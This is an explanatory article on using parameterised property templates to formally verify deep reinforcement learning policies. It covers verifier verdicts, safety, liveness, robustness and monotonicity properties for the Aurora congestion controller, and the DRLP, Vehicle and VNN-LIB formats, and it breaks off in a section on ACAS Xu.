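# Parameterised templates for formally verifying deep reinforcement learning policies

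## What does it mean to verify a learned policy?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers have long applied it to software and digital circuits. In the past decade, researchers have also applied it to neural networks, including those trained by deep reinforcement learning to control robots, vehicles and internet traffic. For example, a requirement might state that an internet traffic controller must slow down whenever packet loss is high. A parameterised template is a requirement with some of its numbers left open, such as the level of packet loss that counts as high. Each choice of numbers produces a specific statement, which a computer program can then try to prove or refute for a given neural network.

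### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-maker, called the agent, by trial and error. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes it as a loop between the agent and its environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each time step the agent observes a state and picks an action. One step later it receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. This change of state is called a transition and may involve chance, so p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for a little less, so the agent tries to maximise r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

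The chapter's example is a robot that collects empty cans. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) go and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1, and a flat battery incurs a penalty of 3 because somebody has to rescue the robot. Searching on a low battery may run it flat. If the probability of that is small and cans are plentiful, the behaviour with the highest expected reward is to keep searching and accept an occasional rescue. This would not satisfy an owner who wanted the robot never to run flat, even though the training had worked as designed. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, make the general point that optimising a reward gives no formal guarantee about the resulting controller.

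Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule that maps each observed state to an action. A small table would be enough for the can robot, but a robot with continuous sensor readings has infinitely many states, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead. In the networks considered here, each unit in a weighted-sum layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by learned weights, adds them up and adds a constant. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces a negative value with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The ReLUs allow the network's graph to bend; without them, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, whose graph is flat.

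How the output becomes an action depends on the task. When there are only a few possible actions, the network typically has one output for each. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) describes a deep Q-network in which each output estimates the long-term reward of one action, and the policy takes the action with the largest estimate. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) discusses an aircraft collision-avoidance network that instead scores every manoeuvre and takes the one with the lowest score. When the action is a quantity, such as the voltage for a motor, the output can be that quantity.

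A policy of the second type can be small enough to check by hand:

N(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1)

The network N has one input, two ReLU units and one continuous output. For x between 0 and 1, the second unit is off, so N(x) = 2x, which rises from 0 to 2. For x between 1 and 2, the second unit is on, so N(x) = 2x − 3(x − 1) = 3 − x, which falls from the peak of 2 at x = 1 to 1 at x = 2.

### Properties and verdicts

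One can prove that a program for computing factorials does so correctly. Albarghouthi explains that no similar proof is possible for neural networks, because people use them for tasks that nobody can define mathematically, such as recognising a cat. But one can often state particular things that a network should or should not do.

Such a statement is a property, and it has the form "for every input satisfying P, the output satisfies Q". P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, write it as

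∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(N(x)).

For a policy with a few discrete actions, Q is usually a comparison between outputs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) uses the example of a robot with three outputs, y₀ for forward, y₁ for left and y₂ for right. P describes the sensor readings when an obstacle is straight ahead, allowing for some noise. Q requires max(y₁, y₂) > y₀, so that the policy never selects "forward" for those readings.

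For a continuous action, Q is often a limit on the action's value. For example, the tent-shaped policy satisfies N(x) ≤ 2 for every x with 0 ≤ x ≤ 2. On the left piece, x is at most 1, so 2x is at most 2. On the right piece, x is at least 1, so 3 − x is at most 2. If the limit is lowered to 1.5, the property is false, because x = 1 satisfies the precondition and N(1) = 2. An input like this, which satisfies P but whose output violates Q, is a counterexample. One is enough to refute the property, though here every x strictly between 0.75 and 1.5 is a counterexample.

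A verifier is a program that does this work for networks too large to handle on paper. It returns one of three verdicts: proven, falsified or unknown. Tools use different names for these verdicts and return "unknown" for different reasons. The field's annual competition sets a time limit for every problem, and a verifier scores zero points if it runs out of time or returns "unknown". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest edition.

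The two definite verdicts rest on different kinds of evidence. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it once and looking at the output, but a proof cannot be checked this way. When two tools in the competition disagree, the organisers therefore require the one that answered "falsified" to supply an input, and they run the network on it. A correct answer of either sort earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, a fair penalty given how little use a verifier is if its users cannot rely on it.

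A verifier is sound if whatever it reports as proven is true, and complete if, given enough time, it decides every case. Neither property implies the other. For example, a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound but would never decide a case. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete by design. To save time, they compute a range of possible outputs that is wider than the true range. If the wider range stays within Q, the property holds. If it extends outside Q, the property may still hold, but the verifier cannot decide. Kresse and colleagues stress that failure to certify a controller therefore does not mean that it is unsafe.

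Definitions of soundness differ slightly over false alarms. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls a verifier sound only if both its proofs and its counterexamples are genuine. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) makes genuine violations a matter of completeness instead, so a sound tool may answer "violated" for a property that holds. Running the network on a supposed counterexample shows whether it is genuine, whichever definition is used.

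A more common source of confusion is whether Q describes the outputs that are wanted or unwanted. Yang and colleagues use it for the output they want. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use it for the output they do not want, because their verifier searches for a violation. To check that a toy network's output always exceeds 5, they ask for an input whose output is at most 5. The search finds the input (0, −1), whose output is 0, so the property is false. In this scheme, "satisfiable" means the property is false and "unsatisfiable" means it is proven. Marzari and colleagues also define their output set as the unsafe one, but then write the safe outputs into it in the obstacle example above, which suggests this mistake is easy to make.

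### Why not just test it?

The usual way to gain confidence in a network is to run it on many inputs. The input space is effectively infinite, as Liu and colleagues note, so these runs cover only a sample of it and can miss violations. For example, the requirement that N(x) ≤ 1.99 on [0, 2] fails only for x between 0.995 and 1.01, which is 0.75% of the interval. A test of 100 points drawn at random has about a 47% chance of missing that range. The two-line proof that N(x) ≤ 2 covers every point in the interval.

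Rare failures take many more episodes (complete runs) to detect. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) shows that a tester needs at least 1/ε episodes to be confident that a policy's failure rate is below ε. A carmaker that wants to rule out more than one crash per 100 million miles has to drive about 100 million miles. The problem also arises in simulation. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand upright for 300,000 episodes, and it fell over about once every 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran 10,000 episodes would have had a better than 90% chance of seeing no falls.

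The same researchers made testing much more efficient by training a second network to predict failures and letting it choose the starting positions. They trained it on data from earlier stages of the humanoid's training, when the humanoid was clumsier. Across five agents, the median number of episodes needed to find a fall dropped from 110,000 to 33. This is a very good way to find bugs, but as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a search that finds no counterexamples does not guarantee correctness.

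Testing exercises the whole system, including the environment, and enough episodes yield a failure rate. A proof about a network gives no such rate, because it covers only the inputs that P admits and treats rare and common inputs alike. A falsified verdict may therefore rest on a state that the policy would hardly ever encounter.

### Actions have consequences

Much of the literature on network verification deals with image classifiers, where the standard property is robustness, meaning that a small change to a picture should not change its label. This property is easy to specify because the labelled picture already provides the right answer, and the engineer only has to decide how large a change to allow.

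There is no list of correct actions to check a policy against. The reward evaluates an action only after it is taken, several actions may be acceptable in the same state, and the best one depends on what happens next. Someone who knows the domain therefore has to specify what behaviour would be unacceptable, and in which states. For example, one property of the aircraft network says that when an intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and flying much more slowly, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500, where lower scores are better. Such thresholds are not obvious, and Albarghouthi, among others, argues that specification is harder than verification. Properties can be easier to specify for controllers than for image classifiers. Amir and colleagues chose to work on networking systems partly because the inputs are hand-designed quantities with a plain meaning, such as the fraction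 of packets lost. A precondition about packet loss is a simple inequality, whereas "there is a pedestrian ahead" is very hard to express as a condition on pixels.

The deeper difference from a classifier is that a policy's action helps determine the next state, and with it the network's next input. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still end up somewhere unsafe, because small errors accumulate over a long run.

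Verifying a learned policy can mean checking a single decision or a run of decisions. Checking a single decision means establishing that the action satisfies Q whenever the observed state satisfies P. This involves only the network and requires no model of the environment. Checking a run of decisions must also account for how each action changes the state. The number of successive decisions considered is the verification depth, k. For example, Aurora is a learned controller that sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet. Amir and colleagues require that it not lower its rate when it observes excellent network conditions, which can be checked on a single decision. They also require that it eventually raise its rate if excellent conditions persist, which can only be checked over a run of decisions.

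The first check cannot replace the second. Kresse and colleagues give the example of a car approaching an obstacle too fast to stop. It has not hit anything yet, so its present state is safe, but no available action will keep it safe. The mistake happened several decisions earlier, when nothing looked wrong.

The same thing can happen to the tent-shaped policy. Suppose its action is added to the state, so the next state is x + N(x). At x = 0.5 the policy outputs 1, and the state becomes 1.5. It then outputs 1.5, and the state becomes 3. The proven property, N(x) ≤ 2, held at both steps, but the state has now left [0, 2], the interval the proof covers.

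Marzari and colleagues consider single-decision tools the most mature part of the field, and note that checks over several steps do not yet have standard benchmarks. Multi-step checks are difficult partly because the environment is hard to model and partly because the problem grows with the number of steps. According to Landers and Doryab, verifying t successive calls to a network is roughly the same problem as verifying one network t times as large.

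## How does a sentence about good behaviour become a template?

Engineers were reusing the forms of requirements long before anyone verified neural networks. By the 1990s, programs called model checkers could search every state of a finite model of software or a circuit for violations of a requirement, but users first had to write the requirement in a formal logic. In 1999, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett showed how hard this was in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, using a requirement for a lift as an example. Between being called to a floor and opening its doors there, the lift may arrive at that floor at most twice. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, this requirement takes six lines of nested brackets.

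Their remedy was a catalogue of patterns, each a common form of requirement with gaps for the user's own conditions. For example, the Response pattern is "P must always be followed by Q". A user finds the pattern that fits, copies its formula in the logic their tool accepts, and replaces P and Q with their own conditions.

To test whether people's requirements fall into a few forms, Dwyer and his co-authors collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, on subjects from avionics to databases. Of these, 511 (92%) matched a pattern in their catalogue. Three patterns made up 80% of the collection: Response, Universality (something always holds) and Absence (something never happens). The same people wrote the catalogue and did the matching, and 304 of the specifications came from them, their collaborators or their students. This probably did not inflate the figure much, since fewer of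 the outsiders' specifications failed to match a pattern. Dwyer and his co-authors had only anecdotes from teaching to show whether patterns help people write specifications faster or more correctly. There was room for improvement, since in about ten of the collected specifications the formula did not match its English description or made no sense.

Each gap in these patterns stands for a whole condition, such as "a server requests registration". Templates for learned policies usually fix the conditions and leave the numbers in them to be filled in. A policy's inputs are mostly continuous measurements, so a condition like "packet loss is high" has no definite meaning until somebody chooses a threshold.

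### From English to a formula

Aurora, the learned controller for internet traffic, comes from *Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). When computers together send more data than a link can carry, packets of data arrive late or not at all. Each sender has to work out from its own measurements how fast it can safely send. After every change of rate, Aurora records three statistics:

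- The latency gradient, i, is the speed at which packet delay is rising or falling. Yang and colleagues call it latency inflation.
- The latency ratio, l, is the average delay divided by the lowest delay seen so far. It is never below 1.
- The sending ratio, r, is the rate at which packets leave the sender divided by the rate at which they reach the receiver. It is also never below 1, and a value of 2 means that packets arrive at half the rate at which they leave.

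The network takes the last ten values of each statistic, thirty inputs in all, and returns a single number, a. A positive output raises the sending rate by multiplying it by 1 + αa, where α is a fixed constant. A negative output lowers the rate by dividing it by 1 + α|a|, and zero leaves it unchanged.

In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (2021), Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues wrote four requirements for Aurora. The original network used a smooth function that their verifier could not handle, so they verified a retrained version that used ReLUs instead and earned similar rewards. One requirement is that Aurora should reduce its rate when it experiences high packet loss on a link with a shallow buffer.

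A buffer is the memory in which a router holds packets that it cannot yet forward. If the buffer is deep, an overloaded link first shows up as delay, because packets queue. If it is shallow, the router soon has to drop packets, so the sender sees heavy loss while the delay stays low. Aurora has no input for buffer depth. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore describe a shallow buffer by its symptoms, and the requirement becomes

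∀x: (−0.01 ≤ iⱼ ≤ 0.01 and 1.00 ≤ lⱼ ≤ 1.01 and rⱼ ≥ 2, for every j from 1 to 10) ⇒ N(x) < 0.

| In the requirement | In the formula | What the choice means |
|---|---|---|
| shallow buffer | −0.01 ≤ i ≤ 0.01 | the delay is almost constant |
| shallow buffer | 1.00 ≤ l ≤ 1.01 | the delay is within 1% of the lowest seen |
| high packet loss | r ≥ 2 | packets arrive at no more than half the sending rate |
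| (not mentioned) | all ten entries | these conditions have lasted for the whole recorded history |
| reduce the rate | N(x) < 0 | any reduction counts, however small |

None of these numbers follows from the English sentence, and Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are "somewhat arbitrary". A network engineer might well think that losing a fifth of all packets is high loss, which would put the threshold at r = 1.25. The engineer might also object that an output of −0.0001 satisfies the formula but leaves the rate practically unchanged.

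### From a formula to a template

Replacing the 2 with a letter c turns the formula into a template. Yang and colleagues use such a template, with r between c and 100. They set an upper limit because they require every input to have bounds. As a result, a proof would not cover a link on which fewer than one packet in a hundred gets through.

The same requirement can yield different templates, depending on which number becomes a parameter. Yang and colleagues also keep the loss threshold at 2 and replace the limit on the output with a parameter c between 1 and 100, so that N(x) < 0 becomes N(x) < c. Aurora then no longer has to slow down, but it must not speed up by too much. In another template, they parameterise both latency conditions, letting the latency gradient range from a to 100 and the latency ratio from b to 100, with a and b at least 1. The link now has long and growing delays,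 so the requirement no longer describes a shallow buffer.

One parameter can also set several bounds. Amir and colleagues, whose tool already had simple built-in templates in 2021, use a single latency slack ε for both latency conditions. The gradient must lie between −ε and ε, and the latency ratio between 1 and 1 + ε. This leaves one number to choose instead of three, but it ties together two quantities that measure different things.

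A parameter also needs a sensible range. In one of Yang and colleagues' templates, as printed, the latency ratio runs from the parameter up to 1.01, while the parameter can be anything from 1 to 100. If the parameter is above 1.01, the interval is empty, so no input satisfies P and the property is true of every network.

### Writing templates in DRLP

Someone has to encode a template in a form a computer can read before a verifier can use it, and it is easy to make mistakes in doing so. Eliyahu and colleagues illustrate their method with a toy network that takes two inputs at each of three consecutive decisions, six in all. Their printed formula is meant to limit how much each input changes from one decision to the next, but its indices link the first input to the second, which belongs to the same decision. Yang and colleagues later reached a different verdict from Eliyahu and colleagues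 on one of the Aurora requirements. They traced the difference to a mistake in the earlier encoding of the property, and report that Eliyahu and colleagues confirmed this.

Yang and colleagues designed a small language, DRLP (Deep Reinforcement Learning Property), partly to make such mistakes less likely. Its syntax is based on Python, which most people in reinforcement learning already use. Their verification tool, Reinfier, translates DRLP scripts for existing neural network verifiers.

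A script has three segments. The first assigns values to variables. The second starts with the marker `@Pre` and contains the precondition. The third starts with `@Exp`, for "expected", and contains the postcondition. If Aurora's network takes the ten gradients first, then the ten latency ratios and then the ten sending ratios, the shallow-buffer template could look like this:

```
_c = [2, 5, 10]
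@Pre
[-0.01]*10 <= x[0][0:10] <= [0.01]*10
[1.00]*10 <= x[0][10:20] <= [1.01]*10
[c]*10 <= x[0][20:30] <= [100]*10
@Exp
y[0] < [0]
```

Without its first line, this is a template in which the number c is left open. The first line supplies three values for c, and the underscore makes Reinfier create a separate concrete case from each.

The letters x, y and k have fixed meanings. As before, k is the verification depth. The matrix x holds the inputs, with one row per decision and one column per input feature, and y holds the outputs in the same way. Indices start at zero, so `x[0]` is the state at the first decision and `x[0][0:10]` is its first ten features. The Python shorthand `[c]*10` means a list of ten copies of c.

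A script that covers several decisions also has to describe how the state changes. The next script adapts the example on the *Reinfier* page of PyPI, Python's public package index. The policy has two state features and one continuous action.

```
_a = [0, 1]
@Pre
[[-1]*2]*k <= x <= [[1]*2]*k
x[0] == [a]*2
for t in range(0, k-1):
    Implies(y[t] > [0], x[t]+0.5 >= x[t+1] >= x[t])
    Implies(y[t] <= [0], x[t]-0.5 <= x[t+1] <= x[t])
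@Exp
y >= [[-2]]*k
```

The first line gives two values for a, so there are two concrete cases. After `@Pre`, `[[-1]*2]*k` builds a matrix of k rows, each containing −1 twice. The full line keeps both features between −1 and 1 at every decision. The next line sets both features to a at the start. The loop covers every decision except the last, which has no successor within the check. If the action is positive, each feature stays the same or rises by at most 0.5. Otherwise, each stays the same or falls by at most 0.5. After `@Exp`, the final line requires the action to be at least −2 at all k decisions.

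The loop allows any next state within half a unit in the right direction, and the property has to hold for every such state. The bounds on x still apply, so if both features start at their upper bound of 1 and the action is positive, they can only stay at 1. If the real system could drift past 1, a proof from this script would not cover it.

DRLP joins the lines of a segment with "and" unless the author asks for something else. For "or" there is the keyword `orange`, a pun on Python's `range`. A block under `with orange:` holds if at least one of its lines holds. A loop can use the keyword as well:

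```
for t in orange(0, k):
    y[t] >= [-2]
```

As a postcondition, this requires the action to be at least −2 at one or more of the k decisions, rather than at all of them. One extra letter changes "always" to "at some point", which is concise but easy to overlook when reading someone else's script.

### The four parts of a precondition

Yang and colleagues divide the precondition into four parts. The state bounds S give the range of every input feature. The initial condition I describes where a run may start. The transition condition T describes which states can follow a given state and action. C contains any extra conditions specific to one property. In the script above, the line with the two matrices is S, the line with `a` is I, the loop is T, and there is no C.

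S, I and T usually describe the system and stay the same from one property to the next, so an author can write them once and reuse them. For Aurora, Eliyahu and colleagues leave I unrestricted because a congestion controller must work under any conditions it encounters, for instance after a change of route. T mostly specifies that the new state contains the old history shifted by one place, with the oldest entries dropped and a new set of measurements added.

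The boundary between the parts is less clear in practice. Yang and colleagues list high packet loss under S, though it might seem to belong in C because it is not a fixed feature of the internet. Since S applies to every state in a run, the loss stays high throughout the check, whatever the policy does. That suits a requirement about persistent loss, but not the requirement that Aurora should recover once the loss stops.

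### Safety and liveness

A safety property is that something bad never happens. Write Run(x₀, …, xₖ₋₁) for the whole precondition: x₀ satisfies I, every state satisfies S and C, and every pair of successive states satisfies T. Write Good(N(x)) for the desired condition on the action. Safety is then

∀x₀, …, xₖ₋₁: Run(x₀, …, xₖ₋₁) ⇒ Good(N(x₀)) and … and Good(N(xₖ₋₁)).

The natural parameters are the thresholds inside Good and the ends of the intervals in S and I. The depth k can also be a parameter, but unlike the others it changes the size of the formula. Sometimes checking a larger k proves nothing more. For example, the shallow-buffer requirement allows a run to start anywhere, so a bad action at the fifth decision of one run would also be the first decision of another. A proof for k = 1 therefore covers every depth.

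A liveness property is that something good eventually happens. For example, Eliyahu and colleagues require that Aurora should not maintain or raise its rate for ever while packet loss stays high. Yang and colleagues write liveness as

∀x₀, …, xₖ₋₁: Run(x₀, …, xₖ₋₁) and no two states are equal ⇒ Good(N(x₀)) or … or Good(N(xₖ₋₁)).

Every "and" on the right has become an "or", and the precondition now excludes runs that return to an earlier state. This exclusion can hide a failure. Suppose a policy alternates forever between two states, A and B, and takes a bad action in both. At k = 2, the run A, B is a counterexample. At k = 3, the run A, B, A repeats a state, so the precondition excludes it. If there are no other runs, the formula is true at k = 3 even though the policy never leaves the loop.

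Eliyahu and colleagues do the opposite and search for the repetition. They count a run as a violation if it returns to an earlier state without a good action in between, because the policy could then repeat that loop forever. This catches the policy that alternates between A and B, but it cannot work if some input never repeats. One input to Pensieve, a learned controller that picks the resolution of streamed video, is the number of video segments still to play, which falls by one at every decision. For Pensieve, they therefore require at least one good action between decision l and decision k, where l is a position in the run, not Aurora's latency ratio. This replaces "eventually" with two numbers, a grace period (l) and a deadline (k), and both are natural parameters.

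### Robustness

A robustness property limits how much the action may change when the input changes. Local robustness concerns small changes around one chosen input x̂:

∀x: |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ| ≤ εⱼ for every feature j ⇒ |N(x) − N(x̂)| ≤ δ.

Here ε is the size of the disturbance and δ is the tolerance on the output. Both are natural parameters for the template, as is x̂. The values of ε and δ depend on each other. In the tent-shaped policy, N(x) = 2x near x̂ = 0.5, so a disturbance of 0.1 needs a tolerance of at least 0.2. For Aurora, Yang and colleagues chose an input with a latency gradient of 2, a latency ratio of 2 and a sending ratio of 10. They let the two ratios move by up to 0.01 and the output by up to 0.05.

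Extreme-value robustness lets a few features go far out of their usual range while the rest barely move. If D is the set of features with extreme values, the property is

∀x: |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ| ≤ Eⱼ for j in D, and |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ| ≤ εⱼ for all other j ⇒ |N(x) − N(x̂)| ≤ δ,

where E is much larger than ε. The size E of the outlier joins ε and δ as a parameter. The author also has to choose D, which is a list of features and not a number. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the network is calm and the sending ratio may be off by up to 20, while the output may move by at most 1. In another, the sending ratio drops slightly below 1. No real network can produce this, because the receiver would be getting more packets than the sender sent, but a faulty measurement could.

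These properties can conflict with the safety property. In the robustness example, a sending ratio of 21 is an outlier to which Aurora should not react much, but in the shallow-buffer requirement the same reading indicates severe packet loss, and Aurora should slow down. Both requirements are reasonable, so anyone who wants both has to decide how to distinguish an outlier from a real problem, for example by how many of the ten entries are affected.

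### Monotonicity

There is a way to formalise "if packet loss is high, slow down" without deciding where "high" begins. One can require instead that more packet loss should never lead to a higher rate. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, study properties of this kind, which they call monotonicity. For an action that should rise with feature i, the property is

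∀x in X, for every s with 0 ≤ s ≤ ε: N(x) − N(x + s·eᵢ) ≤ d,

where X is the range of inputs under consideration and x + s·eᵢ is the input x with s added to feature i alone. In words, raising the feature by up to ε must not lower the action by more than d. The author has to pick the feature, the direction, the step ε and the tolerance d. The formula compares the network's outputs on two inputs, so it needs a special encoding before an ordinary verifier can handle it.

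The direction is easy to get wrong. The general formula in the paper subtracts in the wrong order, so it would limit increases instead of decreases, although the version for Aurora is correct. The direction also depends on how the designer defined the feature. Zangooei and colleagues use a version of Aurora that observes the share of packets whose arrival the receiver has confirmed. When more packets are lost, this share falls but the sending ratio rises, so the same expectation is "increasing" for one feature and "decreasing" for the other.

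The step and the tolerance only make sense together, because a policy that declines steadily over a long range can pass as increasing if the step is small and the tolerance is generous. The tent-shaped policy is not increasing on [0, 2], as it falls from 2 to 1 over the second half. But it falls by only 0.1 for every 0.1 added to x, so it passes as increasing with ε = 0.1 and d = 0.1.

In Zangooei and colleagues' version of Aurora, the network outputs the average of a random action with a standard deviation of 0.5, so tiny differences between two outputs mean little in practice. They therefore use a tolerance, counting a violation only if the average goes from at least 0.25 to at most −0.25, a clear switch from speeding up to slowing down.

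Monotonicity is also a weaker requirement than the original sentence. Zangooei and colleagues point out that a policy with the same output for every input satisfies monotonicity perfectly. Such a policy never speeds up in response to packet loss, but it also never slows down.

### Who chooses the numbers?

The engineer has little choice about some of the numbers. A sending ratio cannot be below 1 because of how the designers defined it. Other numbers depend on the equipment. For example, if the sender can measure delay only to within 2%, a latency condition accurate to 1% is of little use. The sending ratio has an upper bound of 100 mainly because every input needs to be bounded, and k often depends on how long the engineer is willing to wait.

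The remaining numbers depend on what people want from the system and can't be obtained from training or the verifier. For example, how much packet loss should make Aurora slow down, and by how much it should slow, depends on whose traffic it is and who else shares the link. Zangooei and colleagues leave these decisions to domain experts, who need to know what the measurements mean but not how the neural network works inside.

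A template lets the experts choose the constants after seeing how the policy behaves at many values. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest varying the constants for this reason, though they would prefer a method that finds the right conditions automatically. The risk is that people see the verdicts and then pick a threshold that the policy happens to meet. If an operator needs Aurora to slow down at 20% loss, a proof that it does so at 90% is useful, but the policy still fails the requirement.

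## How are the open values filled in to give concrete cases?

A verifier can start only after every parameter in a template is replaced with a number. The substitution is trivial, but tools differ in where the numbers come from and in how many cases a user gets from one specification.

### Lists of values in DRLP

In DRLP, a leading underscore marks a list of values to try. When a script has several such lists, Reinfier forms their Cartesian product, which means every combination of one value from each, and passes each combination to the rest of the script with the underscores removed. An example from Yang and colleagues has one fixed value and two lists:

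```
a = 1
_b = [2, 3]
_c = [4, 5]
```

This gives four concrete cases, in which (b, c) is (2, 4), (2, 5), (3, 4) or (3, 5), and a is always 1.

The underscore is easy to forget. DRLP also uses lists to represent vectors, so without the underscore, `b = [2, 3]` is a single vector, and the condition `x[0] == b` sets the first feature to 2 and the second to 3.

A list also supplies only the values in it, not the interval between them. With `_a = [0, 1]` in the previous section's two-feature script, neither case covers a start at 0.5, or a start with one feature at 0 and the other at 1. To cover all of these, an author can write `[0]*2 <= x[0] <= [1]*2`, which makes a single case for the whole square.

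Reinfier runs the first segment as Python code, so the author can compute a long list instead of typing it. For example, `_c = [i/2 for i in range(2, 21)]` produces 19 loss thresholds for Aurora, from 1 to 10 in steps of 0.5.

The number of cases is the product of the lengths of the lists, so m parameters with v values each give vᵐ cases. The shallow-buffer requirement contains five hand-chosen numbers: two limits on the latency gradient, the upper limit on the latency ratio, the loss threshold and the limit on the output. Ten values for each would give 100,000 cases. If each of the ten recorded sending ratios had its own loss threshold, there would be 14 parameters and 100 trillion cases. Yang and colleagues never use more than three parameters at once in their templates for Aurora.

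Some combinations may be useless. Suppose two parameters are the lower and upper ends of the same interval, and each can be 1, 2 or 3. In three of the nine combinations the lower end is above the upper end, so no input satisfies the precondition and the property is trivially true. Anyone who counts proven cases should remove these first. In other templates, only matched pairs matter, such as a tolerance that is always twice the disturbance. The author can then list values only for the disturbance, `x_eps`, and write `2*x_eps` wherever the tolerance appears.

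### Values from the command line

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues developed Vehicle, a specification language for neural networks of all kinds. A Vehicle specification can declare a parameter without giving it a value:

```
@parameter
epsilon : Real
```

The user supplies the value in the command that compiles the Vehicle specification into a form a verifier accepts, for example by adding `--parameter epsilon:0.1`. Vehicle's *Parameters* documentation page suggests this for values that the specification's author does not know in advance, and for trying several values of ε in one robustness specification.

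Each run uses one value per parameter. To try five values of ε, the user has to run the command five times or call Vehicle from a loop in Python. The specification stays the same, so the user can't accidentally change a condition while editing a number. However, the values are not in the specification, so the user has to record them separately.

Vehicle can infer some values automatically. If a specification uses one dataset of inputs and another of the corresponding outputs, its author can leave the number of examples open. Vehicle then uses the length of the datasets, and stops with an error if their lengths differ.

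Vehicle is under active development, and PyPI lists a release from March 2026. According to Vehicle's *Verifying a specification*, it currently works only with the Marabou verifier.

### One file per case

Most verifiers in the annual competition read VNN-LIB, a common file format for verification problems. The network is stored in a separate file in the standard ONNX format. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the current version in December 2025, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out its formal basis.

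VNN-LIB has no parameters, even in version 2.0. Each side of a comparison must be a literal number, a value from the network, or arithmetic on these. Here is part of the shallow-buffer requirement for c = 2:

```
(declare-network aurora
  (declare-input X real [1,30])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))
(assert (>= X[0,20] 2.0))
(assert (<= X[0,20] 100.0))
(assert (>= Y[0,0] 0.0))
```

The first three lines declare a network with thirty inputs and one output. The word `real` lets the verifier treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although computers round their numbers. The next two lines keep the first of the ten sending ratios between 2 and 100. The last line describes the unwanted output, as in Amir and colleagues' scheme.

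Written this way, the full case needs two lines for each input and one for the output, 61 in all. Changing c from 2 to 5 alters ten of them. Making such changes by hand is tedious, so people who contribute benchmarks to the competition usually generate the files with a script. The template then exists only in the script, and a verifier receives the files as separate problems, with no indication that a proof of one might settle another.

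VNN-LIB 2.0 leaves only the network open. The declaration above fixes only the number and type of the inputs and outputs, and the user chooses the ONNX file when starting the verifier. An engineer can therefore reuse the same VNN-LIB files after every round of training.

VNN-LIB 2.0 also suits templates that compare two inputs, such as monotonicity. Version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output, so users had to merge two copies of a policy into a single network before they could compare its actions. In version 2.0 they can declare the policy twice and mark the second declaration as `equal-to` the first. The verifier can then reuse results from one copy for the other.

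Version 1.0 had no formal definition of its syntax either, and according to Roy and colleagues, different verifiers came to accept incompatible variants. This makes it harder to check a thousand generated files with a second verifier. In May 2026, Roy and colleagues reported that several leading teams had committed to the new standard and that the 2026 competition would include benchmarks written in it.

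### Thresholds in temporal logic

A requirement about a whole run also has time limits to fill in. *RLRom* (Gómez-Ruiz, Donzé and Dang) presents a tool that checks simulated episodes against formulas in signal temporal logic, which combines inequalities on measured quantities with time windows. One example is cart-pole, a standard task in which a moving cart has to balance a pole. The paper defines "the pole is up" as |θ| < ε, where θ is the tilt angle, and requires that within 400 steps the pole starts a stretch of 100 steps in which it stays up. ε, 400 and 100 could all be parameters.

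RLRom keeps the settings for the environment, the formulas and the training in separate sections of a configuration file, so a user can change a threshold without touching the rest. When it trains a policy, it saves a complete copy of the configuration with the result. This is good practice for templates in general, because a verdict is of little use without a record of the values it applies to.

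RLRom monitors episodes and does not prove anything about the ones it has not run. For each requirement, it returns a numerical score as well as whether the episode passed. The score for |θ| < ε is the margin, ε − |θ|. If ε is 0.05 and the largest tilt during the steadiest 100 steps is 0.03, the score is 0.02. The same episode would satisfy the requirement for any ε above 0.03 and fail it otherwise, so one run is enough to check every value of ε for that episode.

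### An early example: ACAS Xu

Researchers checked families of concrete cases on a neural controller well before DRLP existed. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues studied ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It either reports that an aircraft is clear of conflict or advises it to turn left or right, weakly (1.5 degrees per second) or strongly (3 degrees per second). The original design looked up the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which engineers had computed by solving a decision problem similar to those in reinforcement learning. Because of concern that the table needed too much memory for certified aircraft hardware, they trained neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes to replace it.

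The advice from these 45 networks depends on seven quantities. The designers had already filled in two of them, the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. They trained a separate network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of this time. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes the other five quantities as inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft.

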